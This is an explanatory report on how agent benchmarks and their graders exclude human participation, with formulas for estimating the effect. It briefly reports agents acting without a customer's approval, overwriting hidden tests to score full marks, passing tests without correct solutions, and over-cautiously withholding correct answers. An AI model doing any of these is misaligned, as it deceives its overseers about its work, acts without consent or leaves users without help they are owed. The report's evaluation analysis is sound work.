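# Agent benchmarks that cannot score AI systems working with a person

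## What an agent benchmark measures and where a person could fit in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer, looking up and changing records, or writing to a customer. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, together with the software that runs and grades each attempt. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and follow progress, and companies use them to choose what to build or buy. In most agent benchmarks, the agent receives an instruction, works without help, and earns credit if the finished result passes a check.

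Agents in everyday use differ in how much they involve a person. An *autonomous system* carries a task from instruction to result without a person. A *bounded system* stops at set points for a person's information, judgement or approval, or it gives advice and leaves the action to the person. For example, an airline might let a booking agent search for seats freely but forbid it to change a ticket until the passenger agrees. Both designs can use the same model and be tested on the same benchmark, and the autonomous one may well score higher. The meaning of that difference depends on how the benchmark works.

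### The parts of a benchmark

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, defines the usual terms. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and testers often run several because a model's output varies. The agent acts inside an *environment*, which may be a computer with files on it or a mock airline database. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message and action. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader* is the logic that turns the transcript, the outcome or both into a score. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent's transcript ends with a message saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

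Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of command-line work, such as compiling code and configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a sealed-off computer environment, a suite of tests that check the result, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a time limit for each task in version 2.1, counted in real elapsed seconds. The tests run even after the limit has passed, so an agent that finished the work but failed to stop in time can still earn the full mark. An agent that spent all of that time waiting for a person's reply would have done no work for the tests to check.

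The *scaffold* is the software that passes information between the model and the environment. Terminus-2, the reference scaffold for Terminal-Bench, is about as simple as a scaffold can be. As *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) explains, the model produces keystrokes, and the scaffold executes them in a terminal and returns the text on the screen as the model's next input. When the history grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold condenses it. This loop repeats with no step at which a person could speak.

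Testers can replace Terminus-2 with their own scaffold, which may change the score. Anthropic therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and its scaffold working together. In this report, the thing being tested is a broader *configuration* that includes the model, the surrounding software, the permissions, and any person with a defined role. Two configurations can have the same model and differ only in whether a person is available to answer questions.

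### Pass@1 and pass@k

Many graders give a trial a one if the final result passes every required check and a zero otherwise, a standard called *end-to-end success*. The usual headline score is then *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Run a task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then

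pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose an agent tries a task ten times and succeeds three times. Its pass@1 is 0.30. Ten attempts form 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain two failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

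Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k, one of the field's standard metrics, assumes an oracle that has seen the tests in advance and picks the system's best attempt. A programmer who receives five suggested completions has no such oracle and must read them. The system's score therefore depends on a selection that a person has to make in practice, and it is calculated as if that selection took no effort and was always correct.

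Some tasks do not allow a second try. If a booking agent puts a passenger on the wrong plane, the next attempt starts from the wrong booking. For such tasks, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The agent with three successes in ten has a pass^2 of 3/45, or about 0.07. When k is one, pass^k and pass@k are the same.

### One rebooking, two designs

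*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that varies how much a simulated person may take part. One of its examples, a flight rebooking, shows how the two designs interact with the grader. A passenger with a business-class reservation asks for the cheapest flight on the day after. The passenger wants economy and has two particular flights in mind, but the opening message mentions neither.

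The autonomous system looks up the reservation and finds a business-class ticket. It commits the change without asking the passenger anything and keeps the same cabin. The trial fails because the grader checks for an economy ticket. The system has also altered a booking without permission.

The bounded system reads the same message and asks which cabin and which flights the passenger wants. After the passenger answers, the system presents an itinerary. The passenger accepts it, and the system asks for permission to update the reservation. It commits the change, the step at which money would move, only after the passenger says yes a second time. The grader finds that the reservation is in economy on the right flights, and the trial passes.

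If the same bounded system runs on a benchmark where nobody replies, its question about which cabin the passenger wants goes unanswered, and the trial ends with the old reservation still in the database. Many graders would have no way to detect that the question was useful. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, for example, success is binary, and *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes the test as an exact match between the final database and the one that a reference run produces. Under that rule, a sensible but unanswered question scores zero, the same as cancelling the passenger's whole trip by mistake.

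This kind of grader can also pass a trial that should fail. If the autonomous system had guessed economy and happened to choose the right flights, the database would have matched and the trial would have passed, although no one had approved the change. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing a booking or cabin. Yao and colleagues, whose earlier benchmark supplied the airline setting, acknowledge the weakness: an agent can process a return without the customer's confirmation, break the policy, and still receive the full reward. They accept this because comparing databases is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

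So a grader that checks only the final database gives the bounded system no credit for seeking approval and doesn't penalize the autonomous system for skipping it. Designers can choose to check other things. Barres and colleagues list five kinds of check, including whether the agent told the customer the necessary facts and whether the transcript meets a condition written in ordinary language, and designers select which of the five each task uses.

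### What a person can supply

In the rebooking, the passenger did three different jobs. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes all three. People provide information that the agent lacks or cannot reliably infer, such as payment details, login credentials or an unstated constraint. They give feedback on the agent's output, from a simple rating to a detailed correction. They also keep control, with the authority to redirect, override or halt an action.

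Wu and colleagues call these clarification, which applies to the task's input; feedback, which applies to an existing output; and control, which determines whether and how an action goes ahead and who carries it out. Either the agent or the person can start the exchange. For example, the agent may ask for the missing fact, or the person may volunteer it.

The kind of remark depends on what it does, not just its wording. "Do not send that message" is control if it stops a message about to go out. A complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. Asking a person which account to use is clarification, but asking them to log in is control because it hands them the action.

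Each kind of help needs something different from the benchmark. Clarification needs someone who knows the missing fact, feedback needs a draft the person can see, and control needs a pause before the action takes effect. A benchmark can support one kind and leave out another. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, a language model plays a customer who can state preferences and give consent but cannot see the agent's dealings with the database, so the customer can correct only what the agent reports. In Barres and colleagues' telephone-support tasks, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools. The customer can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent asks.

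### The Human Agency Scale

How much a person does is separate from what kind of help they give. The usual measure of how much they do is the five-level Human Agency Scale, which *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced for a survey of American workers. That paper labels the levels H1 to H5, but the table uses Wu and colleagues' labels, A1 to A5. The table's last column applies each level to the rebooking.

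| Level | Name | Who does the work | The rebooking at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | The agent, with no human involvement | The agent picks the cabin and commits the change |
| A2 | Minimal human input | The agent, with input at a few key points | The agent picks the flights; the passenger confirms the final change |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Both, in repeated exchanges | The agent asks about the cabin, shows an itinerary and waits for authority |
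| A4 | Agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent carries out much of the work | The passenger volunteers constraints, steers the search and can overrule a choice |
| A5 | Human-driven | The person, continuously; the agent supports | The passenger makes the change; the agent looks up fares and drafts options |

An autonomous system sits at A1. Bounded systems are spread across the other positions, from an agent that stops once for a signature to an adviser that never makes changes to the booking itself.

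Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not inherently better, since different work suits different levels. They devised the scale to describe tasks, and workers use it to rate how much collaboration a task needs for a good result. They define the middle level, A3 or "equal partnership", as one where the person and the agent together outperform either alone. Wu and colleagues use the levels as test settings. At A1, their software withholds the tools for contacting a person and does not show the agent that there is anyone to contact. At A3, it opens all three channels, and at A4 the person may also step in unasked. Here A3 sets only who may do what, and the test measures whether the partnership beats the agent alone. Readers who see "equal partnership" in a results table therefore need to check which meaning applies.

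### Reading a gap between two designs

Suppose a company tests both designs on one benchmark and the autonomous system scores higher. The difference between the two scores under that benchmark's rules is the *measured gap*. It can show how much performance is lost by keeping a person involved for oversight only if a person took part in the test. If nobody could answer the bounded system's questions, its score measures how it performs without the person it depends on, and few companies would deploy it that way.

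*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation as a procedure that maps the evidence it admits to a judgement. The claim a score can support therefore depends on what evidence is admitted and how it is judged. A benchmark that records a whole interaction but scores only final success supports a narrower claim than one that also measures, say, recovery from mistakes. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that allows no human reply and checks only the end state supports a claim about unattended work, but provides no evidence either way about work with a person.

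Test designers leave people out for understandable reasons. Automated trials are cheap, and a team can repeat them with every new version of a system. Yao and colleagues observed in 2024 that benchmarks for language agents often supplied all the information at the start, and on such a task a question about the cabin would be a wasted step. The rules may also explain only part of a measured gap. A bounded system may ask for facts it could have looked up, stop over minor matters, or fail to use the answer it receives. The person may answer wrongly, and answering always takes time.

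The *rule effect* is the part of the gap that disappears once the rules let the person play the intended role. Its size varies enough from case to case that it needs its own calculation. To separate it from real weaknesses of the bounded design, a tester needs results for the agent alone, the person alone, and the person with the agent. A benchmark with no place for a person can supply only the results for the agent alone.

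## Checking a benchmark's rules for what they exclude

A benchmark's rules are rarely all in one document. The paper describes the tasks and the scoring, the code fixes what an agent can do during a run, and the submission rules determine which systems may enter a leaderboard. Testers also choose a prompt, a scaffold and sometimes a time limit, so two scores on the same benchmark can come from different rules. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects. It keeps people out through a sentence in an appendix, where the prompt given to every agent includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions."

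Six questions, asked in this order, bring out most of what matters for a bounded system:

1. May anyone answer the system during a run?
2. What happens when it stops to ask?
3. Does the task already contain all the information needed?
4. Is success all or nothing?
5. Does the time limit run while the system waits?
6. Does the benchmark record the minutes that people spend?

If nobody can answer the system, the remaining questions help to show how much that costs it.

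### Replies and pauses

The list of actions open to the agent usually determines whether anyone can answer its questions. According to the model report *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the agent on Terminal-Bench can only issue shell commands, so the command interpreter will treat a question typed into the terminal as a faulty command.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that an agent has to solve by changing the code. It has two kinds of leaderboard result, and what the rules exclude may differ between them. To compare language models, SWE-bench gives each one only a problem and a simple loop with a command-line shell. The full leaderboard accepts a much wider variety of systems, including some that generate several attempts and review them. The submission rules determine whether a person may do part of that reviewing, so an auditor has to check them separately.

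Even after reading the code, an evaluator may not know what happens when an agent asks a question during a run. The software might end the trial, wait until time runs out, or send a stock reply such as "continue". An easy way to find out is to run a dummy agent that asks one sensible question on every task and then does nothing.

The dummy's score is also worth knowing, because it may not be zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that supplied the airline setting. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks it passed, the customer requests something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. A bounded system that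 stalled on every task would pass the same ones however poor its questions were, so only a score above the dummy's can count as credit for asking well.

### Information already in the task

A complete task description makes questions unnecessary. For SWE-bench Verified, human annotators checked that each description was clear and that an agent could solve the problem with the information available. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 1,865 software problems, goes further. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro* that solving such a problem in practice usually takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers. They wrote what those exchanges had established into the tasks. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect for new functions.

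People did contribute to these tasks, but only before the run began. Deng and colleagues say that the benchmark therefore measures the ability to implement a change from detailed instructions, not the ability to resolve ambiguity. They add that real software tasks can be underspecified and that running the benchmark without the requirements is "potentially interesting". On the tasks as published, an agent that stops to ask about the requirements is mostly asking for information it already has, so a low score for asking is fair.

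Some tasks have the opposite fault, in that they omit a fact the agent needs and give it nobody to ask. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of those, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests failed any solution that changed the database file by even one byte, a condition the instruction never mentioned. A careful engineer might well have asked whether the file could change, but the agent had to guess because Terminal-Bench gave it nobody to ask.

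Buchanan and colleagues added the condition to the instruction when they repaired the benchmark as version 2.1. Their repairs raised scores most on tasks where the instruction and tests had disagreed. These gains roughly indicate how much missing information had lowered the scores of agents working alone, although some of these tasks had tests that rejected good solutions, which asking a colleague would not have fixed.

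### Scores and clocks

All-or-nothing scoring is the norm for software tasks. A Terminal-Bench task counts as solved only if every test passes, and SWE-bench Verified and Pro also use tests to decide whether a task is solved. A bounded system that completes nine steps out of ten and hands the last to a person gets the same zero as one that did nothing. The scoring can also give no credit for a reviewer's work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct solution. If a system had paused for review on one of those tasks and the reviewer had caught the error, its score would have been no higher.

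Time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from 6 to 200 minutes depending on the task, according to *No More, No Less* (2026), and they count real elapsed time. Waiting ten minutes for a colleague to reply would use up the shortest limit but only a twentieth of the longest. SWE-bench Pro instead capped its agents at 50 turns, so if a question takes one turn, it uses 2% of the allowance, however long the answer takes to arrive.

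A time limit alone can produce a large gap between two systems' scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for about 68% with some scaffolds. When they ran GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, the scores differed by 20 percentage points, and a longer time limit closed the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limit cut a 30-point gap to 5. None of these agents was waiting for a person, but if a slower scaffold can lose 20 points to the time limit, a system that pauses for a person's replies could lose as many, even if its work is just as good.

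Different runs can also treat unfinished work differently. In a study of agents working in teams on Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) scored unfinished tasks as zero and kept all 89 tasks in the average. Version 2.1, as described earlier, still tests the work after time runs out. An auditor therefore needs the rules of the particular run as well as those of the benchmark.

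The time people spend helping the AI system is the easiest item to overlook. If a benchmark allows help, its score means little without a record of how long people spent answering questions, reading drafts and approving actions. A tester who adds a person to a benchmark that didn't allow help will need to start recording this time.

### The answers for nine benchmarks

The table applies the six questions to nine benchmarks. OSWorld tests the use of desktop software, GAIA tests general assistants on questions that take several steps to answer, and WebArena tests work on websites. "Not stated" means the benchmark's evaluation rules give no answer. "Not checked" marks an entry the reader would still need to look up in the benchmark's paper, code or submission rules. The entries for OSWorld, GAIA and WebArena come from the reviews by Zhu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, so they are less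 certain than the others.

| Benchmark | Can anyone answer? | If the system stops to ask | All information in the task? | Success | Limit while waiting | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Not in the shell-only runs; full leaderboard not checked | Not checked | Yes, annotators checked | Tests must pass | Not checked | Not checked |
| SWE-bench Pro | No role for a person in the settings | Not stated | Yes, added by people beforehand | Tests must pass | 50 turns; time limit not stated | Not stated |
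| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No, shell commands only | No reply | Intended; version 2.1 repaired gaps | Every test must pass | Clock runs; 6 to 200 minutes | Not among the listed budgets |
| OSWorld | User only sets the task | Not checked | Not checked | Final state must match | Not checked | Not checked |
| GAIA | User only sets the task | Not checked | Not checked | Answer must match | Not checked | Not checked |
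| WebArena | User only sets the task | Not checked | Not checked | Text or state must match, or a model judges | Not checked | Not checked |
| τ-bench | Yes, a simulated customer | Customer replies | No, the customer holds some | All or nothing, mainly by final database | Not checked | No real person takes part |
| τ²-bench | Yes, a simulated customer who can sometimes act | Customer replies | No, the customer holds some | All or nothing, by checks chosen for each task | Not checked | No real person takes part |
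| Remote Labor Index | No, the prompt forbids questions | No reply | Yes, in the brief and files | Reviewers accept or reject the whole project | One hour by default in one setup | Hours for the original human work only |

None of the nine has an entry showing that it counts a real person's time during a run. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer benchmarks of long office tasks, including TheAgentCompany and GDPval, and found that only one, DeskCraft, included work that a person and an agent do together.

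### Forbidden, impossible or limited to facts

Three different arrangements can keep a person from doing the intended job, and they distort a bounded system's score in different ways.

The Remote Labor Index has a rule against human input. If a bounded system obeys the rule, the test measures it without its defining feature, which is asking a person for input. If it asks anyway, it disobeys an instruction and loses time on a question that nobody will answer. To measure the bounded design, a tester has to change the prompt and find someone who knows what the client wanted.

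Terminal-Bench has no rule of this kind in its basic setup, but it gives the agent no way to reach a person. The fix is technical and involves adding a tool that sends a message to a person and returns the reply, and deciding how to count the time spent waiting. The original tasks and tests can stay as they are. The change may make little difference if the instructions are already complete, since clarification would add nothing, though feedback on a draft could still help.

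Customer-service benchmarks give the agent someone to talk to, which makes their limits easier to miss. Xuan and colleagues classify τ-bench as a test of interaction with users, and WebArena and OSWorld as tests of tools and environments. But a simulated user may only supply facts and preferences. In a comparison of earlier benchmarks, Wu and colleagues rate the user in τ-bench and in ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, as partly active but unable to take actions. They rate the user in UserBench, where the agent has to draw out preferences that the user states only indirectly, as fully active but also unable to take actions. Of these benchmarks, only τ²-bench gives the user both an active role and actions to perform.

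If a benchmark's simulated user only supplies facts, it can reward a system for asking which cabin a passenger wants, but not for having a person check a draft for mistakes or take over a payment. The simulated airline customer in τ-bench can also consent to a change, but the grader does not check whether the customer did. On such a benchmark, a bounded system that asks questions may score well while one that relies on expert review gains almost nothing, even if the reviewer would prevent more errors in practice. Before using the score, a company should work out which of these jobs its own staff would do.

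### Why automatic approval doesn't solve the problem

Testers who want to run a bounded system on a benchmark without people can take the shortcut of writing a script that answers "yes" whenever the system requests approval. The run then finishes, and its transcript shows a series of approvals.

The trouble is that an approval is useful only if the answer could have been no. Let p be the chance that the system proposes a wrong action, and let d be the chance that the approver catches it. Then

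chance of carrying out a wrong action = p × (1 − d)

If the system proposes a wrong action one time in five and a person catches three-quarters of those, a wrong action goes through 5% of the time. The script catches none (d = 0), so wrong actions go through 20% of the time, as they would if the system never stopped. Replacing the person with the script turns the bounded system into an autonomous one that sends a few extra messages. It might perform slightly better than a system that never pauses, because writing out a proposal could lead the model to detect a mistake, but that benefit would not come from oversight.

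Wu and colleagues' flight rebooking is an example. The failed attempt described earlier came from their fully automatic setting, where the software tells the agent never to ask questions and treats approval as already given. In the successful attempt, the simulated passenger both supplied the missing cabin class and authorized the change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval. However, the designers do classify automatic approval as full automation, A1 on their own scale.

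A script that always agrees also can't answer most clarifying questions, such as "Which cabin would you like?" Replacing it with a script that always refuses doesn't help, because the system would then avoid mistakes but never complete a booking.

Testers can still legitimately use automatic approval to see how far the underlying model gets without interruption. A full comparison needs this agent-alone condition. Testers should label the result "agent alone, approvals automatic", not "bounded system".

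### The Remote Labor Index: accepting or rejecting a whole project

The Remote Labor Index shows how several exclusions can build up in a benchmark with a clear purpose and careful grading. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure how much remote work AI systems could automate from start to finish. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files, and added some projects from other sources. The benchmark has 240 projects in areas such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5 hours.

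No people take part in the runs, partly because of how the researchers chose the work. They left out types of job that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, and those that require a team. Where a brief was unclear or a file was missing, they got the answer from the freelancer and completed the project description so that the agents wouldn't have to ask. In one test setup, an agent also had a default limit of one hour per session.

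Three reviewers grade each project, and the majority decides. Each reviewer reads the brief, looks at the professional's work and judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's. Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, which is high for judgements about design and video.

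Mazeika and colleagues considered giving points for separate requirements, but in early trials they found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. That is a good reason to judge the whole project for finding out whether a client can do without the freelancer, but a weaker one if a freelancer will be there to finish the work. Reviewers could stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable, so a nearly complete animation with one corrupted file could get the same result as an empty folder. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupted or otherwise unusable files. It is unknown how many of these a professional could have repaired quickly.

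The index has a second measure, which registers partial progress. Reviewers compare the work of two AI systems and choose the one that is closer to acceptable, and the researchers convert many such choices into an Elo score, a rating devised for chess players. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent completed fewer projects than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.3% compared with 2.1%) but had a higher Elo score (454 compared with 441). These differences are small, but they show that the system that finishes more projects need not be the one whose unfinished projects are closest to done. However, Elo scores only compare AI systems with each other, and don't measure how much time a person would need to complete either system's work.

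The best automation rate in October 2025 was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240, by an agent called Manus. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents improved this much while still working unaided, which suggests that the ban on questions was not what held most of them back in 2025. The reviewers' most common complaint that year, poor quality, also suggests this. The rules may matter more now, because a person can rescue little of the work when agents fail at nearly everything, but a system that succeeds on two projects in five probably comes close on many others. The automation rate records all of those as failures. Only a test with freelancers using the system could show how many of them the freelancers would save.

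### What the existing audits check

Two large projects review agent benchmarks for hidden faults, but neither treats human participation as something to check.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* contains 43 items in three groups. The first group covers whether a passing score means that the agent did the task, for example whether the tests include unusual cases. The second covers whether the task is a sound test of the intended ability, including whether it is solvable and whether the agent has no access to the answers. The third covers reporting, such as confidence intervals and the results of agents that do nothing. In the checklist, people verify test cases, provide a standard for automated judges, and serve as a baseline, but no item addresses whether a person may help during a run.

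Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found serious problems of the kinds it covers. Seven benchmarks had flaws in how they judged success, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any work.

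Zhu and colleagues built the checklist largely from existing benchmarks and their known faults, concentrating on benchmarks that major AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Most of those had no place for a person, which is probably why the checklist omits human participation. The checklist already asks designers to state which ability they want to measure and whether the subject is a model or an agent framework, so it would be easy to add a third option, a configuration that includes a person. The rule that an agent must have no access to the correct answer would need some thought, because it is harder to apply when the agent can question someone who knows the answer.

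The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a shared system for running benchmarks and comparing results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used it for 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They varied the model, the scaffold and the benchmark, but not human participation. They reported accuracy, dollar cost and token count (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). Their software treats an agent as a function that receives a task and returns its responses. A developer could write an agent that contacts a person before responding, but neither the dollar cost nor the token count would include the person's time.

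Kapoor and colleagues inspected transcripts and found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights, an error that asking for approval could have prevented. They also found that caution lowered some models' accuracy on AssistantBench, a test of web research that instructs agents not to guess. These models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed the instruction so strictly that they withheld correct answers because they were unsure whether they had found enough information. If a person had been available, the agents could have shown what they had found and asked whether it was enough.

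## Calculating how much of a gap comes from the rules

The size of the rule effect depends on how often a bounded system stops for a person and how often it succeeds once the person has replied. Three numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- *q* is the share of tasks on which the system stops for a person.
- *c* is the share of the other tasks on which it succeeds.
- *r* is the share of the stopped tasks on which it succeeds after a person answers.

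If nobody answers, the stopped tasks fail and the system earns credit only for the others:

score without answers = (1 − q) × c

If a person answers, the successes on the stopped tasks are added:

score with answers = (1 − q) × c + q × r

The difference between the two scores is the rule effect:

rule effect = q × r

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) studies a close parallel, classifiers that pass some cases to a human expert, as when a hospital's software leaves certain diagnoses to a doctor. The expected error of the combined system is the classifier's error on the cases it keeps plus the expert's error on the cases it passes on. The expert makes the decision on those cases, whereas a bounded agent usually keeps working after the person replies. The agent's r therefore depends on both the quality of the reply and what the agent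 does with it.

A stopped task can pass without an answer. Doing nothing is the correct result on some of τ-bench's airline tasks, and some systems guess and continue when no reply comes. If g is the share of stopped tasks that pass without an answer, the rule effect is q × (r − g). The simpler formula applies when g is zero.

### An invented example

Suppose a bounded system attempts 100 tasks, with invented values of q = 0.4, c = 0.7 and r = 0.8. The system stops on 40 tasks and completes 42 of the other 60, so it scores 42% without answers. With answers, it also completes 32 of the 40 tasks it stopped on, and scores 74%.

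An autonomous system scores 60% on the same tasks. The bounded system is 18 points behind it when nobody answers and 14 points ahead when somebody does. The rule effect is therefore 32 points, which is larger than the measured gap of 18 points, so the order of the two systems reverses.

The result depends heavily on r, which a benchmark without people cannot measure. It is therefore useful to calculate how high r must be for the two systems to tie. If the autonomous system scores A, then

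break-even r = (A − (1 − q) × c) / q

Here that is (0.60 − 0.42) / 0.4, or 0.45. If both designs use the same model and do equally well on the 60 tasks where the bounded system never stops, this is the autonomous system's success rate when it guesses on the other 40. It completes 42 of the 60, as the bounded system does, so its other 18 successes come from the 40 tasks where the bounded system stops. Stopping improves the score only if the answers lead to success more often than guessing does. That is hard to achieve for a system that stops over minor matters, where a guess would nearly always be right.

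### Giving the autonomous system help too

So far, only the bounded system has had a person's help, but a company that runs an autonomous system could also have someone review its results. Suppose one review turns 20% of the system's failures into successes. This *rescue rate* is invented too, though it lies within the 18% to 23% that *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured on freelance jobs. The review then rescues 8 of the autonomous system's 40 failed tasks, which raises its score to 68%. The bounded system's lead shrinks from 14 points to 6, and the break-even r rises to (0.68 − 0.42) / 0.4, or 0.65.

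| r | Bounded system's score | Against the unaided rival (60%) | Against the aided rival (68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 42% | 18 points behind | 26 points behind |
| 0.45 | 60% | Level | 8 points behind |
| 0.65 | 68% | 8 points ahead | Level |
| 0.80 | 74% | 14 points ahead | 6 points ahead |

If r were 0.55, the bounded system would beat the unaided rival but lose to the aided one. A tester who gave human help only to the bounded system would then credit its design with an advantage that came simply from having that help. Both systems therefore need the same *human budget*, the amount and kind of human help that the test allows.

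The comparison above is still not quite equal. The bounded system received 40 answers, but a reviewer may have to read all 100 of the rival's results to find the failures and rescue 20% of them. If the reviewer reads only 40 results, chosen at random, about 16 will be failures and about 3 of those will be rescued. The rival then scores 63%, and the bounded system leads by 11 points instead of 6. Counting interventions is also crude, because answering "economy, please" takes seconds, while checking a finished report may take half an hour. A fairer rule gives each system the same number of minutes with the same kind of person and lets it use that time as it was designed to.

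### Tasks that leave little to ask

The value of q depends on the tasks as well as the system. A sensible bounded system rarely needs to stop on the fully specified, machine-checkable tasks that benchmark designers prefer, so the rule effect is small on those tasks. The effect may be larger for a company whose requests are vaguer.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They found that 88% of the real requests contained a problem statement and little or nothing else, against 7% of the benchmark descriptions. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, without changing the underlying problem or its correct solution, and ran seven models on both versions. Success rates were 6.4 points lower on average on the rewritten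 tasks, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second.

The agents in that experiment could not ask questions, but the results suggest how much asking might help. Across four of the models, telling the agent what the software should do instead raised success on bug fixes by 8 points on average. Steps for reproducing the fault made no measurable difference. An agent that asked "what should happen instead?" on every bug and received the benchmark's own wording would probably gain about 8 points. That is far less than the 32 points in the invented example, because these agents guessed when information was missing, and many of the guesses were good enough. In coding, the rules would be more likely to have a very large effect on a system that halts when nobody replies. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and a real conversation could provide more information than one fixed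 sentence.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes between fixing a problem from its original report and fixing it from an edited specification, as in SWE-bench Pro. A score for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

To see how much the missing tasks could matter, a tester can use a formula from Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* If a benchmark leaves out a share W of the work that a claim is meant to cover, then

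gap on all the work = (1 − W) × gap on the kept tasks + W × gap on the excluded tasks

Suppose both systems have had equal help and the autonomous one leads by 6 points on a benchmark of fully specified tasks. If 60% of a company's requests are vaguer ones that the benchmark excludes, the bounded system ties overall if it leads by 4 points on those requests, since 0.4 × 6 equals 0.6 × 4. Going from 6 points behind to 4 points ahead is a shift of 10 points, which equals the measured 6 points divided by W, the excluded share of requests (0.6).

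The formula cannot calculate the gap on the excluded tasks, so someone has to measure it. Li audited ten benchmarks from other fields, such as product recommendation and document retrieval, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. Li restored the excluded part of one of them, a benchmark about relations between words. Only one of 15 comparisons between models then reversed on the main measure, and that reversal disappeared on a second measure. A large excluded share is a good reason to run more tests, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

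The preference for checkable results may also exclude the work that benefits most from a person's feedback on a draft. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a client will like the tone of a brochure. Some of this bias remains even when people do the grading. For *UpBench*, which was built partly to study human feedback, Yi and colleagues had freelancers grade AI work. They kept only jobs that needed no substantial follow-up questions, and wrote criteria that a grader could check in a minute or two. They acknowledge that these criteria miss taste, polish and communication. The benchmark is therefore useful for measuring the value of corrections, but much less so for measuring the value of clarification.

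### Software tuned to the benchmark

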